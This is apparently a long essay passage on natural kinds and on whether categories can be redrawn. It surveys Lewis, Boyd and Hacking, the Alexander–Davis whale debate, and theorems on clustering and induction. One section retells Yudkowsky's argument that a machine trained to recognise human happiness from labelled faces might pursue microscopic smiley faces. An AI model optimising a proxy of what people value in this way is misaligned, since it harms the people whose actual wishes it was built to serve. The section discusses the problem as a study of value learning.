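The American philosopher David Lewis gave a more austere version of realism. Any collection of things forms a class, including the class of everything grue. Lewis held that only "an elite minority" of classes have boundaries set by objective sameness and difference in nature, and he expected physicists to discover the most elite of them. He called the corresponding properties natural. Things that share a natural property are not, as Hatef quotes him, "entirely miscellaneous".

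Lewis's account of naturalness is a direct reply to Goodman's point that each language's colour words look contrived when defined in the other language. Lewis could grant that the definitions of "green" and "grue" have the same form, because he holds that naturalness belongs to the property and not to the word or its definition. Green can therefore be more natural than grue even in a community that has only ever spoken of grue and bleen.

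But Lewis took naturalness to be basic and did not explain it by anything else, which limits its use. Physicists do not list green among the fundamental properties, and wolves are even further from that list. Lewis therefore needs degrees of naturalness, with green closer to the fundamental properties than grue is, but he offers no procedure for measuring the distance in a case like jade or wolves. Boyd's account gives an investigator a mechanism to look for, and it applies as readily to a wolf as to an atom. This makes it more useful than Lewis's for judging category systems, although Lewis's is the cleaner answer to the riddle.

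### The question Goodman set aside

The realist's main argument starts from the fact that some categories keep yielding good predictions and others don't. People have used both sorts for centuries, so the difference must be explained by something about the things themselves, not by a history of use.

Boyd builds a careful form of this argument from the way scientists test theories. Any set of results fits endlessly many theories, and scientists consider only the few they find plausible. Researchers testing a blood pressure drug will check that the two groups of patients do not differ in age, but not whether the patients' surnames have an even number of letters. They decide what to check by drawing on what they already believe about hearts, kidneys and drugs, including much that nobody can observe directly. If those beliefs were badly wrong, the researchers would regularly ignore the correct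 explanation, and their predictions would fail. Since the predictions mostly succeed, Boyd concludes that the background beliefs must be approximately true.

A cautious opponent could accept that the background beliefs record which sorts of prediction have worked before, but deny that they are a reliable guide to unobservable causes. Boyd calls this an induction about induction and allows that a sensible philosopher could hold it. He points out that even this opponent has to adjust categories to how things actually behave, so both sides reject the idea that people may draw the boundaries of a useful category wherever they like.

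Goodman set this question aside. Someone who wants only to state which predictions people accept can leave out the history, just as a grammarian can state the rules of English without explaining how they arose. But Goodman also held that categories are right because they are entrenched. That view competes with the realist's explanation, so he can't dismiss it as a different subject.

The history of jade shows how much Goodman's refusal leaves unexplained. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour separated jadeite from nephrite and named it. The word "jadeite" had no record of use, yet it was immediately a better guide to a stone's density than "jade" had been after centuries of trade. Goodman could say that the new word inherited some standing from "mineral". That would explain why mineralogists were willing to use it for predictions, but not why the predictions came true, which depended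 on the stones' composition and crystal structure.

The argument is weaker against grue itself, because every success of "green" so far has also been a success of "grue". A realist will say that traces of chromium typically make emeralds green, and that the date on which someone examines a stone has no effect on the chromium. But a speaker who uses "grue" will say that chromium makes emeralds grue, and all the evidence so far fits that too. Boyd doesn't claim to have a neutral proof. He denies that any rule of induction can be justified in advance of all experience, and he thinks people always reason from what they have already learned. The realist can better explain why "jadeite" has been more successful than "jade", but with grue the realist relies on accepted beliefs about causes, much as Goodman relies on accepted habits of speech.

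### Whether there are any natural kinds

Hacking holds that the discussion of natural kinds has run its course. He allows that classifications can be more or less natural, but argues that "there is no such thing as a natural kind", meaning that no class, sharp or vague, both contains all the natural kinds and is useful for anything. The stock examples include tigers, lemons, gold, heat, multiple sclerosis and the colour yellow. A tiger is a kind of animal and gold is a kind of metal, but Hacking asks what heat is a kind of. He also observes that philosophers now defend incompatible theories, so one school's best example is not a natural kind according to another. In Brian Ellis's theory, for instance, electrons qualify and horses don't.

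Slater replies that disagreement on its own is weak evidence that a subject is empty. Theorists disagreed about phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, because it did not exist, but early students of electricity also disagreed, and electricity is real. Slater traces the disagreement over kinds to philosophers looking closely at biology and finding that essences did not work there. He doubts that a single theory can both cover every scientific category and say what in the world each one corresponds to, and he recommends that theorists attempt less.

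Hacking made a more specific objection to Boyd's account. White phosphorus catches fire in air, and phosphorus almost never occurs uncombined in nature. White phosphorus does not keep itself steady, so the idea of homeostasis seems useless for one of the oldest examples of a natural kind. This is a stronger objection to Boyd's word "homeostasis" than to his idea. A lump of white phosphorus may not last long, but while it lasts, its properties go together because of how its atoms are arranged. If that arrangement counts as a mechanism, phosphorus fits the account. But "mechanism" then covers both the mating of wolves and the bonding of atoms, which have little in common.

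Earlier, Hacking had argued that when a category rests on a loose family of resemblances, it is people who put things into the family. Boyd agrees that this may be true of some categories. In the case of wolves, he would answer, interbreeding holds the family together, and it did so before there were any people to notice. (Hacking also argued that people change in response to how others classify them, which raises separate problems for categories such as psychiatric diagnoses.)

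Hacking's concessions matter more than his denials for the choice between the two standards. He accepts that some classifications are more natural than others, and that facts about nature may be what makes a class relevant to a community. A team designing labels can therefore still ask whether the world supports one set better than another, though if Hacking is right, there is no official list where the team could look up the answer.

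### Overlapping classifications and an empty word

The British philosopher John Dupré accepts natural kinds but thinks there are far too many of them for a single correct scheme, a view he once called promiscuous realism. Biologists can group organisms by form and function or by ancestry, and the groups cut across each other. Hacking gives a similar example from physics. Some isotopes of rubidium and of other elements have atoms that are bosons, a class of particles that can gather in a single quantum state. A chemist groups all the rubidium together, while a physicist who cools atoms to near absolute zero may want to group the bosons, whichever element they belong to. Neither class contains the other, and both support excellent predictions.

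Some realists resist the idea that several classifications can be right. The biologist Michael Ghiselin held that if his preferred classification of living things is not the right one, then some other one is. The rubidium case makes this hard to believe of classification in general. Yet Dupré's view gives little support to the claim that any scheme will do, because several schemes can be right while vastly more are wrong. Grouping rubidium atoms by the weekday on which a laboratory bought them, for example, predicts nothing about their chemistry or their behaviour in the cold.

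A subtler complaint is that "natural" is just another word for "projectible". Quine's formula is that a projectible predicate is one that is true of the things of a kind. If we recognise kinds by the success of predictions about them, this explanation is circular. Hacking says that calling the categories we use in induction "natural kinds" adds nothing to calling them kinds. He suggests deleting every mention of natural kinds from any helpful discussion of a science, and guesses that the result will be clearer. He also notes that induction works best with artefacts, which people build to behave reliably, so success at prediction can't be what sets natural things apart.

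The complaint is fair against anyone who uses "natural" as a compliment for categories that happen to work, and Lewis is exposed to it because he leaves naturalness unexplained. Boyd is less exposed because he appeals to a mechanism that holds a category together. If interbreeding is what makes wolves a cluster, then the descendants of wolves cut off on an island by rising water may slowly come to differ from the mainland population, making predictions from one group to the other less reliable. We couldn't infer this from past successful predictions alone. We could still drop the word "natural", as Hacking wants, provided that we keep the claim about the mechanism. This account also covers artefacts, since a factory that makes a million identical kettles is a mechanism that keeps properties together.

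### Interests choose the question

Dupré's overlapping schemes show that nobody can ask which classification is right without saying what it is for. Several philosophers have concluded that people choose the question according to their interests, but facts about the world determine whether a classification answers it.

On Boyd's view, a category has to answer to the world only to the extent that people use it for induction or explanation. A biologist who defines "gene" has to follow the facts closely, because biologists use the word to explain and predict. Someone who defines "fish fork" can draw the line almost anywhere, since little beyond table setting depends on it. Being legally married in New York State falls in between. Its legal definition involves consent, a psychological matter that people can get wrong, and properly ordained clergy, which is largely a matter of convention.

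Muhammad Ali Khalidi, another philosopher of science, develops this into a general account of scientific categories. He thinks of a kind as a highly connected node in a network of causes, where a few core properties give rise to many others. Different sciences may study different parts of the network and so need different categories for the same things. He thinks only purposes that concern knowledge, rather than practical or aesthetic ones, help to determine the kinds. Slater quotes his view that all the categories of science can be "corrigibly considered natural kinds". The word "corrigibly" matters because scientists have often had to withdraw a category.

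The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall gave interests a larger role in a 2015 proposal. She suggests that natural kinds are categories that would serve both us and a wide range of inquirers with different aims and mental abilities. She calls them bottlenecks, because many different routes of inquiry pass through them. An ecologist who studies diet, a vet who studies disease and a geneticist who studies ancestry would all do well to treat wolves as a group, whereas the category of fish forks is useful to few people other than diners. Franklin-Hall regards her view as anti-realist, since a category qualifies by being useful to inquirers. Her view leaves open how different from us the imagined inquirers may be, and the more varied they are, the fewer kinds there will be. A realist could accept her test and ask why such different inquirers would benefit from the same categories. For wolves, the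 likely reason is that a mechanism holds many properties together, so the grouping helps with almost any question about the animals. Experiments on whether separately trained networks arrive at the same groupings are a rough counterpart to her test.

One objection to this position is that if interests determine the question, someone whose classification has failed can always claim to have been asking a different one. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, answers this in a discussion of language models by requiring researchers to state the target, the task and what would count as failure before they see the results. "Interests select the projective claim, not its truth," he writes. If the classification then fails on the stated cases, the researchers must revise it, narrow it for future use or abandon it.

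Reynolds classifies working arrangements, each consisting of a language model and whatever documents, tools, sensors and reviewers can affect its output on a given task. He sorts them by the routes through which facts can reach and correct the output. One arrangement might search a library of medical guidelines, and another might take readings from an instrument. He predicts that the library will mainly help with questions whose answers are in the guidelines, and the instrument with questions about a particular patient's current condition. If the library alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against his distinction.

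Reynolds also describes a simpler model, based only on how much relevant information each arrangement receives, that could make his categories unnecessary. If this model, fixed in advance, predicts new combinations of route and task equally well, he says, his claim to have found projectible categories fails. So far he has tested the comparison method only on simulated data, which he says cannot establish the claim because whoever writes the simulation decides what produces the results. His paper is therefore a clear example of the rule, but it does not yet provide evidence that his own categories meet it.

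Goodman also allowed kinds to be chosen according to purpose, so he could accept much of this. The remaining disagreement is about failed categories. Under Reynolds's rule, once a research community has declared its purpose and found that its categories don't serve that purpose, those categories are wrong, even if everyone keeps using them.

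## Whether categories may be redrawn to suit human purposes

Under Reynolds's rule, researchers judge a category by a purpose they declare in advance, and he has prediction in mind. People also want categories to help them divide work between ministries, get an insurance payment, or be kind to somebody in distress. Bloggers who write about rationality and AI, many of them on the forum LessWrong, have argued for years about whether aims like these can justify moving a category's boundary, with the whale as their stock example.

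### Solomon's ministries

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that categories may be drawn to suit human purposes in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned sea creatures, and *behemah* covers legged land creatures. The traveller cites genes and the tiny hairs on a whale's skin, but Solomon only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and has ships, while the Ministry of Behemah is inland and employs hunters on horseback.

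Alexander treats "whales have little hairs" as a fact and "whales are not a kind of fish" as "negotiable", like a national border. A border can serve its purposes badly, but it can't be factually incorrect, and people sometimes accept an odd one for a good reason. When he wrote, Turkey held a small plot inside Syria because an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks was buried there.

He then applies this to gender. He thinks most people assume that chromosomes decide the unclear cases, while the transgender movement proposes that self-identification should. Since he regards neither rule as true or false, he would choose the one that spares people suffering. He wrote the post just after admitting a suicidal transgender man to the hospital where he worked.

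Zack Davis, another blogger, answered Alexander in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He quoted Alexander without naming him, to keep the philosophy apart from the politics, and so later called the post a "stealth reply" in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*. Davis thought many people were getting the philosophy of language wrong for political convenience.

Davis accepts that a word can have more than one legitimate boundary, but he requires a category to capture some statistical structure in the world, and he thinks that kindness can't supply that structure. He grants that ancient sailors had good reason to put dolphins and salmon under one word. Someone who has never seen a dolphin and knows only that it lives in water can correctly predict that it has fins and a streamlined body. But if he also predicts that it lays eggs, because 97 per cent of known fish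 species do, he will be wrong. Dolphins resemble fish in some properties and mammals in others, so both groupings capture something real.

### A hundred sea animals

Suppose a fleet catches 100 sea animals, 90 fish and 10 whales, and a clerk on shore wants to know whether each one breathes air. (Assume that none of the fish do.) Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the sailors use one word for everything in the catch, the clerk can only say of each animal that it has a 10 per cent chance of breathing air. His uncertainty per animal is

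−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

If sailors use one word for everything in the catch, a clerk who always guesses "gills" makes ten mistakes, but the clerk makes none if they say "fish" or "whale".

Another clerk only wants to know whether the animals live in the sea. He can learn that with certainty from one word, so he loses nothing. Solomon is in much the same position.

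The same arithmetic can count against the zoologist's categories. If a zoologist classes the ten whales with 90 cows, sheep and pigs as mammals, an official who must send a ship or a horseman for each animal has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which to send. The categories *dag* and *behemah* would have removed that uncertainty.

Davis is right that once somebody has chosen a question, facts about the animals being classified determine how well a category system answers it, whatever words people prefer. But as Alexander points out, those facts don't determine which question to ask. He is also right that a category boundary can't be factually incorrect, but people use categories to make predictions, and those can be incorrect.

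The calculation makes the two-word scheme look better than it is. Telling the clerk "fish" or "whale" takes 0.47 bits of information, exactly what he lacked, so for this one question the sailors are just giving him the answer in different words. The word "whale" is useful because he can also use it to answer questions about milk, hair and live birth. The measure also can't explain why anyone should stop at two words, since a separate name for every animal would leave no uncertainty either. People need a set of words small enough to learn, and each word has to let them apply what they know about one animal to others with the same name.

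Davis argues, with a numerical example, that someone who calls whales fish but still predicts that they breathe air is keeping two categories in mind. Things of one kind measure about 1, 2 and 3 on three scales, and things of another kind measure about 2, 4 and 6. A person merges the two kinds into one class, sees a thing that measures 2 on the first scale, and still expects 4 and 6 on the others. If he were reasoning with the merged class, he would expect its averages, 3 and 4.5, so he must still have the second kind in mind. In the same way, a Solomon who knows that the big *dag* come up for air has two categories and one word for them. His own predictions are as good as anyone's, but people who hear only his word predict less well.

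Davis states a harder objection in a later post, *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*. Dolphins and fish do form a cluster, so preferring ancestry to visible features looks like an arbitrary choice that matters only to specialists. Boyd's account of mechanisms helps answer this objection. Life in water shapes an animal's outside, while common descent affects nearly everything about it, including features nobody has examined yet. A vet who has to guess how a dolphin's kidneys will handle a new drug should start from cows rather than tuna. Ancestry is therefore the better guide to most questions about an animal's body, though still not to Solomon's questions.

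### What redrawing costs other people

Davis's clearest case concerns job titles. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the other third have high pay and a grand one. A job-seeker can tell the pay from the title, which gives her about 0.918 bits of information. Employers then notice that people like grand titles and give them to half of the badly paid jobs. Now a grand title means high pay only half the time, and a title gives only about 0.25 bits of information about pay. The employers may have meant well, and the first clerk given the title of vice-president may benefit when he looks for his next job, but everyone who used titles to learn about jobs is worse off.

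A category can also do harm because of how it divides things. In a later example, Davis takes a number drawn at random from 1 to 8. Learning whether it is odd or even gives one bit of information, as does learning whether it is above or below 4.5, because each answer rules out half the possibilities. Before either answer, the best guess has an average squared error of 5.25. Learning "odd or even" reduces that only to 5, while learning "high or low" reduces it to 1.25. "Odd or even" is therefore a poor category for estimating the number's size, but a teacher who wants to sort pupils into pairs needs it. Davis accepts that the choice of what to measure depends on what people value.

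Davis objects when people value the boundary itself. He imagines a programmer who writes software to separate blue, egg-shaped objects that contain vanadium from red cubes that don't. The supplier receives two dollars for each object the software labels as an egg and one dollar for each cube. The programmer, who secretly owns part of the supplier, moves the boundary so that some cubes count as eggs. The average squared error in predicting an object's properties rises from 1.38 to 4.12, and the factory ruins drill bits on cubes. If the score includes the supplier's income as well as accuracy, the new boundary scores higher than the original. Davis calls this partial deception, and holds that a category that misclassifies some share of things has the same effect as lying about that share.

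One reader replied that openly announcing a new definition deceives nobody, since listeners can allow for it. This seems right about honesty, but the redefined term still leaves out information. Suppose a dealer announces that by "gold bars" he means gold bars and also silver bars with odd serial numbers. His customers know what he means, but they can't tell from the receipt how much gold they have bought.

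Alexander and Davis end up closer than they began. In a note that Davis dates to December 2019, Alexander added that the way the world is usually leaves only a few plausible definitions, and that the penalties get worse the further a definition strays from them. Davis considers campaigners who want plant-based substitutes to count as "meat". He concedes that this wording might be the right thing to say if it prevented enough animal suffering, though it would make people's predictions worse.

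People still disagree about whether kindness is a legitimate reason to choose one boundary over another when the facts allow both. That depends a good deal on how many questions one label is used to answer. Hospital staff need to know how to address a patient and whether to offer cervical screening. Self-identification answers the first question and anatomy the second. Chromosomes are unreliable for both, since, as Alexander mentions, some people with a Y chromosome have female bodies and grow up as girls. With two fields, staff can be considerate and keep accurate records, so much of the conflict comes from using one field for both purposes.

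### Why a learner may miss what people value

Alexander and Davis both discuss people who already have a category and consider redrawing its boundaries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and writes about the dangers of AI, was concerned with a machine that has to learn the category from examples.

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) shows how a bias in Mitchell's sense can reduce the number of examples a program needs. The program has to learn which days are good for tennis from four features of the weather, which give 24 types of day. If it is open to every possible category, it has to see all 24 types before it can be sure. If it has a bias toward simple boundaries and considers only simple rules, such as "warm and humid", it has 109 candidates, and about seven examples are enough if each rules out half of those left.

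Later that year, in *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that human values don't have simple boundaries. He was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and more intelligent machines to be rewarded according to what the first machines had learned. Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would not miss a distinction that is trivial for people.

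Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from knowing which class they belong to. The machine can distinguish a molecular smiley face from a smiling child, just as it can distinguish one child from another. Its training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, so both "human smiles" and "anything smile-shaped" fit every label, and the second category may well be simpler. People reject the second because they know what they wanted the machine for, and the labels don't include that information.

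Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on what people value. He imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal because they care much more about their brains, though nobody needs the distinction to predict what either poison will do. So doctors can agree on every detail of a brain-damaged patient's condition and still disagree about whether she has died.

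The same word can be natural in one role and unnatural in another. An office worker decides whether an odd bit of wire is a paperclip by trying it on some paper. That test works because she wants paperclips only for what they do. It would not settle the question for a being that valued paperclips for their own sake, which would have to decide whether a molecular paperclip was the kind of thing it cared about.

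Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, give evidence that some emotion concepts refer only to a state of mind, while others, including happiness, also involve a moral evaluation. If so, a machine's judgments about who is happy could differ from people's even if it measured states of mind perfectly.

Yudkowsky was writing about systems that learned from labelled pictures. Today's language models are trained on a vast amount of human argument, including about what counts as real happiness, and would easily reject the smiley faces as examples of it if asked. This weakens his example more than his argument. He points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether turning off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody was on life support then. Text has the same gap when technology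 creates a case that people haven't yet argued about.

### What "unnatural" is relative to

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, asked whether even "grue" is unnatural everywhere. He imagined a planet where several green suns are always in the sky and a blue sun rises and sets. Emeralds always look green there, and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds look green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up. The inhabitants have an everyday word for such stones, "grue", and can identify some of them at any hour with a hardness test.

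Unlike Goodman's emeralds, these diamonds change in appearance. But the example still shows that a predicate whose definition mentions time can be a good guide to unexamined cases if something in the world, here a second light source, connects colour with time. Nothing on Earth connects the two in this way, so people have no use for the word.

Armstrong concludes that categories are natural relative to the universe one lives in. Energy is another of his examples. Its definition, a sum of terms for height, speed, temperature and composition, might at first seem as contrived as "grue", yet physicists can't do without it. In a universe with different laws, the same sum would be useless.

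None of this supports the view that people may draw boundaries as they please, since the suns and the laws of physics determine where the inhabitants draw theirs. Armstrong adds that the planet's "grue" and our "white" refer to the same underlying property, a tendency to reflect both green and blue light. A reader objected that turquoise also reflects both but isn't white, and Armstrong agreed that the match is imperfect. With a red torch, the inhabitants could tell turquoise from diamond and would have reason to split their category. Different surroundings can therefore lead people to different categories, and further investigation can make those categories more alike.

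### Shared words and disputed verdicts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general reply in comments on Davis's work. He thinks that the word "tree" stands for everything about particular trees that bears on other trees. Once someone knows all of that, examining one more tree tells her nothing further about the next. Wentworth suspects that few groupings pass this test and that those that do are well separated, with no others arbitrarily close to them. If so, that would explain how a child and a parent can settle on the same meaning after a handful of examples. (He later turned the idea into theorems about what he calls natural latents.)

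People can also fix a meaning by law or custom, as legislators do with "adult". Wentworth replies that such definitions have to use other words, which probably rest on natural concepts in the end, as "adult" depends on "year" and "birth". The same could be said of value-laden categories. The boundary of "poison" follows fairly simply from facts about human metabolism and what people mean by "dead", though it would look very irregular to someone who considered only the chemistry.

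This reply shows that people who argue about values can understand one another, but not that they will agree, because they can share the elements of a definition and still combine them differently. One test of a category is whether two people who knew all the relevant facts, and wanted to predict the same things, could still disagree about its boundary. They could not disagree in any way that mattered about jadeite or most poisons, or about whales once they had said whether they were asking about lungs or ships. They could still disagree about "happiness" when it means a life worth wanting, and about "person" when it determines whether a killing is murder.

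Some categories depend only partly on human purposes. In *You Don't Want A Purely Biological, Apolitical Taxonomy Of Mental Disorders* (2023), a post on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the outer boundary of "mental disorder" can't be purely biological, because the label makes insurers pay for treatment and carries a stigma. He thinks panic disorder should count and a meditator's bliss should not, even if similar feedback in the mind produces both. Values decide whether panic belongs on the list of disorders, but whether it is one condition or several is a question for research, which can test whether its symptoms occur together and whether one mechanism produces them.

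Where values set the boundary of a category, an engineer has to ask people where it lies, much as Goodman's standard would require, because no laboratory test can find it. Their answers are facts about the world, and a system can learn to predict them. But Yudkowsky regards moral argument as the way people draw and redraw these boundaries, so a system that predicts today's answers perfectly may be wrong about the answers people will give after arguing about a new case.

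## What theorems show about finding categories in data

Where values don't set a category's boundary, a team could give a program a table of measurements and let it form the groups. Computer scientists and statisticians have proved several theorems about what such a program can do, and most of them show limits. These limits usually come from the source Goodman identified, the words people choose to describe things before sorting begins.

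### Scoring green and grue

Corter and Gluck (2013), in *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization*, describe a score called category utility, which they developed in the 1980s. They explain it through a guessing game. A player guesses the features of an object she can't see, and then guesses again after hearing that it belongs to a category *c*. The utility of *c* is the average gain in correct guesses:

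P(*c*) × [Σ P(*f* | *c*)² − Σ P(*f*)²]

P(*c*) is the share of objects that belong to the category, P(*f*) is the share of all objects that have feature *f*, and P(*f* | *c*) is the share of the category's members that have it. The sums cover all the features. The squares come from assuming that the player guesses each feature as often as it occurs. If 70 per cent of the objects are green, she guesses "green" 70 per cent of the time, so she correctly guesses "green" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time.

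Suppose we have two green stones and two blue ones, and we examined one of each colour before *t*. We describe each stone by its colour and by whether we examined it before *t*. With no category to go on, the player guesses each attribute correctly half the time. If she hears that the stone is green, she always gets the colour right and still gets the other attribute right half the time. She gains an average of 0.5 correct guesses, and half of the stones are green, so "green" scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The grue stones are the examined green one and the unexamined blue one. Hearing "grue" leaves both attributes at even odds, so "grue" scores 0.

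Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would describe the same stones by when they were examined and whether they are grue or bleen. In this description, "grue" settles one attribute and scores 0.25. "Green" covers one grue stone and one bleen stone, one examined and the other not, so it settles neither attribute and scores 0.

| How we describe the stones | Score of "green" | Score of "grue" |
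|---|---|---|
| time and colour | 0.25 | 0 |
| time and grue or bleen | 0 | 0.25 |
| time, colour, and grue or bleen | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The description therefore decides the result, and putting both vocabularies into it only produces a tie.

Goodman's argument is easier to make about four stones with unrelated attributes than about stones whose attributes go together. Suppose a collection is half jadeite and half nephrite, and ten two-way properties, such as high or low density, always distinguish the two minerals. "Jadeite" then scores 2.5. If half of each mineral was examined before *t*, a class made up of the examined jadeite and the unexamined nephrite scores 0. To reverse these scores, a speaker would have to replace all ten descriptions with grue-like ones that switch at the same date. The formula allows this, but it takes much more contrivance than renaming one colour.

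Corter and Gluck designed category utility to predict which categories people find natural, and it does this well. People who see a robin usually call it a bird rather than a robin or an animal. Psychologists call this middle level of generality the basic level. Simpler measures don't pick it out. The chance that something with a certain feature belongs to a category is always highest for the broadest categories, and the chance that a member of a category has the feature tends to be highest for the narrowest. In one experiment, people learned nonsense names for sixteen drawings of imaginary tools, sorted at three levels. They were quickest to confirm the middle-level names and slowest with the most specific ones, and average category utility put the levels in the same order. In another experiment, psychologists built three hierarchies so that people would be quickest at a different level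 in each. Category utility predicted the order of the reaction times apart from one tie, while each of the simpler measures failed in at least two hierarchies.

The tools in the first of these experiments varied in size and in the shapes of their handles, shafts and heads. People notice these features without help. So the score can predict which categories people will prefer once somebody has listed the features people attend to, but it gives no reason for attending to those features.

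### Counting every property

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that all objects are equally alike if, to avoid choosing a description, we include every possible property and give them all the same weight.

For the four stones, the proof is by counting. It assumes that for every collection of stones, there is a property that only those stones share. There are 2⁴ = 16 collections, including the empty one. Any two stones belong together to exactly four of them: the pair alone, the pair with either of the other stones, and all four stones. The two green stones therefore share as many properties as the two grue ones, which differ in both colour and date. In general, among *n* objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Watanabe named this the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count a young swan resembles a duckling as much as two ducklings resemble each other.

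The ugly duckling theorem implies that anyone who thinks ducklings resemble one another more than they resemble swans has to give some properties more weight than others. Goodman and David Lewis could both accept this, but Lewis would give more weight to his elite classes and Goodman to well-entrenched predicates. The theorem doesn't support either choice.

### Hume's problem or Goodman's

In the counting argument from the start, exactly half of the rules that fit the training data give "yes" for any new input. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert began proving in the 1990s, imply a similar result for whole methods of learning. Every method, whether it uses a neural network or a coin toss, classifies half of unseen cases correctly when we average over all possible concepts it might have to learn.

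*How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc 2018) sketches a short proof. Suppose a method learns a concept from training examples and then classifies nine out of ten new cases correctly. Another concept agrees with this one on every training example and gives the opposite answer on every new case. The method receives the same examples, so it gives the same answers, and this time it gets one out of ten right. Every concept can be paired with another in this way, so the method's average accuracy on new cases across all concepts is one half.

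Machine learning researchers, including Wolpert, usually present these theorems as a version of Hume's argument about induction. Lauc thinks the theorems should be compared to Goodman's riddle about "grue" instead. The proof shows that the same training data support both a concept and its twin, so too much follows from the data, whereas Hume's argument would imply that nothing does. The twin is also constructed the way Goodman constructed "grue", by agreeing with the ordinary concept on examined cases and differing from it on the rest. Goodman gave only one example, while the theorems cover all learners and all concepts, so Lauc restates the riddle in a more general form. In his version, a method projects predicates no better than chance when its success is averaged over all possible languages.

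His reading fits the proof well, though the average also partly reflects Hume's view. Treating all concepts as equally likely assumes that examined cases carry no information about unexamined ones, which is one way to formalize Hume's remark that the past places no logical restriction on the future.

The average is also the result's weakest point as a guide to practice, because nobody has to learn every possible concept. Lauc notes that if we consider only some concepts, the theorem still holds only if the selection is closed under permutation, meaning that for each concept it contains, it also contains every concept we could make by shuffling that concept's labels among the inputs. Only a tiny fraction of selections are like this, so almost any restriction lets some methods do better than others. But a restriction to grue-like concepts would do this too, and it would favour methods that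 predict blue emeralds. Lauc asks whether we could express Goodman's entrenchment mathematically as the restriction. That might give a program a bias based on past use, but the theorem would not show that the bias was good.

### Three demands that conflict

Clustering means grouping data so that members of a group are more alike than members of different groups, without any labelled answers to copy. The program gets a list of objects and a distance for each pair, a number that is larger the less alike they are. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) sets out three simple properties that one might want in any clustering method and proves that no method has all three.

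Scale invariance means that the groups stay the same if we multiply every distance by the same number, as when we convert inches to centimetres. Richness means that the method can produce any grouping, given suitable distances. Consistency means that the groups stay the same after any change that should reinforce them, which is one where no two members of the same group move further apart and no two members of different groups move closer together.

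Richness requires that the method put every object in its own group for some set of distances, A, and put all the objects in one group for another set, B. If we multiply every distance in B by a number large enough to make each greater than the corresponding distance in A, scale invariance requires the method to still put all the objects in one group. But we could also have reached these enlarged distances by starting from A and moving the objects apart. Every object in A is alone, so moving them apart can only reinforce the grouping. By consistency, the method must therefore keep every object in its own group, which contradicts the result from scale invariance.

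The proof uses those two extreme groupings only to keep it short. A method with scale invariance and consistency can never return one grouping for some distances and a finer version of it for others. For example, it could not sort one collection of stones into jadeite and nephrite and another collection of the same size into varieties of each.

Common methods each lack at least one of the three properties. Single linkage, for example, starts with each object in its own group and repeatedly joins the two nearest groups, so it needs a stopping rule. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it lacks richness. If it stops when the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart, it lacks scale invariance. If that distance is instead set as a fraction of the largest distance in the data, it lacks consistency.

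Several researchers think consistency is the condition to drop. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, point out that members of a group can move closer together unevenly, so that one loose group becomes two tight ones. A sensible method might then report an extra group, but Kleinberg's consistency condition forbids this. They suggest choosing the number of groups separately, at the point where adding one more group improves the fit by the largest factor. Under their weaker form of consistency, a method must return the same groups after a reinforcing change only if the best number of groups has not changed. Single linkage meets this weaker condition and Kleinberg's other two.

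K-means, one of the most popular methods, meets the revised conditions only for favourable data. It takes a number *k* from the user and looks for *k* centres that minimise the sum of the squared distances from the objects to their nearest centres. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that it meets the conditions if every object is more than 5.3 times as far from any other group's centre as from its own, and no group is more than one and a half times as large as another. Jade might meet such a requirement if someone measured the right properties. Wolves and coyotes in eastern North America would not, because their populations blend into one another, and biologists most need help with such cases.

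Kleinberg's theorem concerns how groups should change when the distances between data points change. It takes the distances as given, so it does not rule out a correct grouping. A realist can accept the theorem and say that if the data contain real kinds, several imperfect methods would reach the same answer when given the right distances.

### Who chose the distances

Somebody still has to choose the distances. Suppose a team measures four pieces of jade: a green and a white jadeite, and a green and a white nephrite. The jadeite has a density of 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre and the nephrite 3.0. The team also scores greenness from 0 to 10, giving the green stones 8 and the white ones 1. A program set to find two groups from the unadjusted measurements will pair the stones by colour, because a difference of 7 outweighs a difference of 0.3. If the team records density in kilograms per cubic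 metre, the difference becomes 300 and the program pairs the stones by mineral. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only changes that multiply every distance by the same factor. Putting the measurements on a common scale first, as a statistician would, makes the two groupings tie in this example.

In 2023 *Philosophy & Technology* published a dispute about how much this matters, which Mollema (2024) recounts in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". He saw no reason to think that a program could compute every natural kind, so he did not define natural kinds as whatever ideal clustering would find. He also allowed for more than one right answer. A program given unlabelled photographs of two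 breeds of cat and two breeds of dog can reasonably return two groups or four, because each grouping is suited to a different question.

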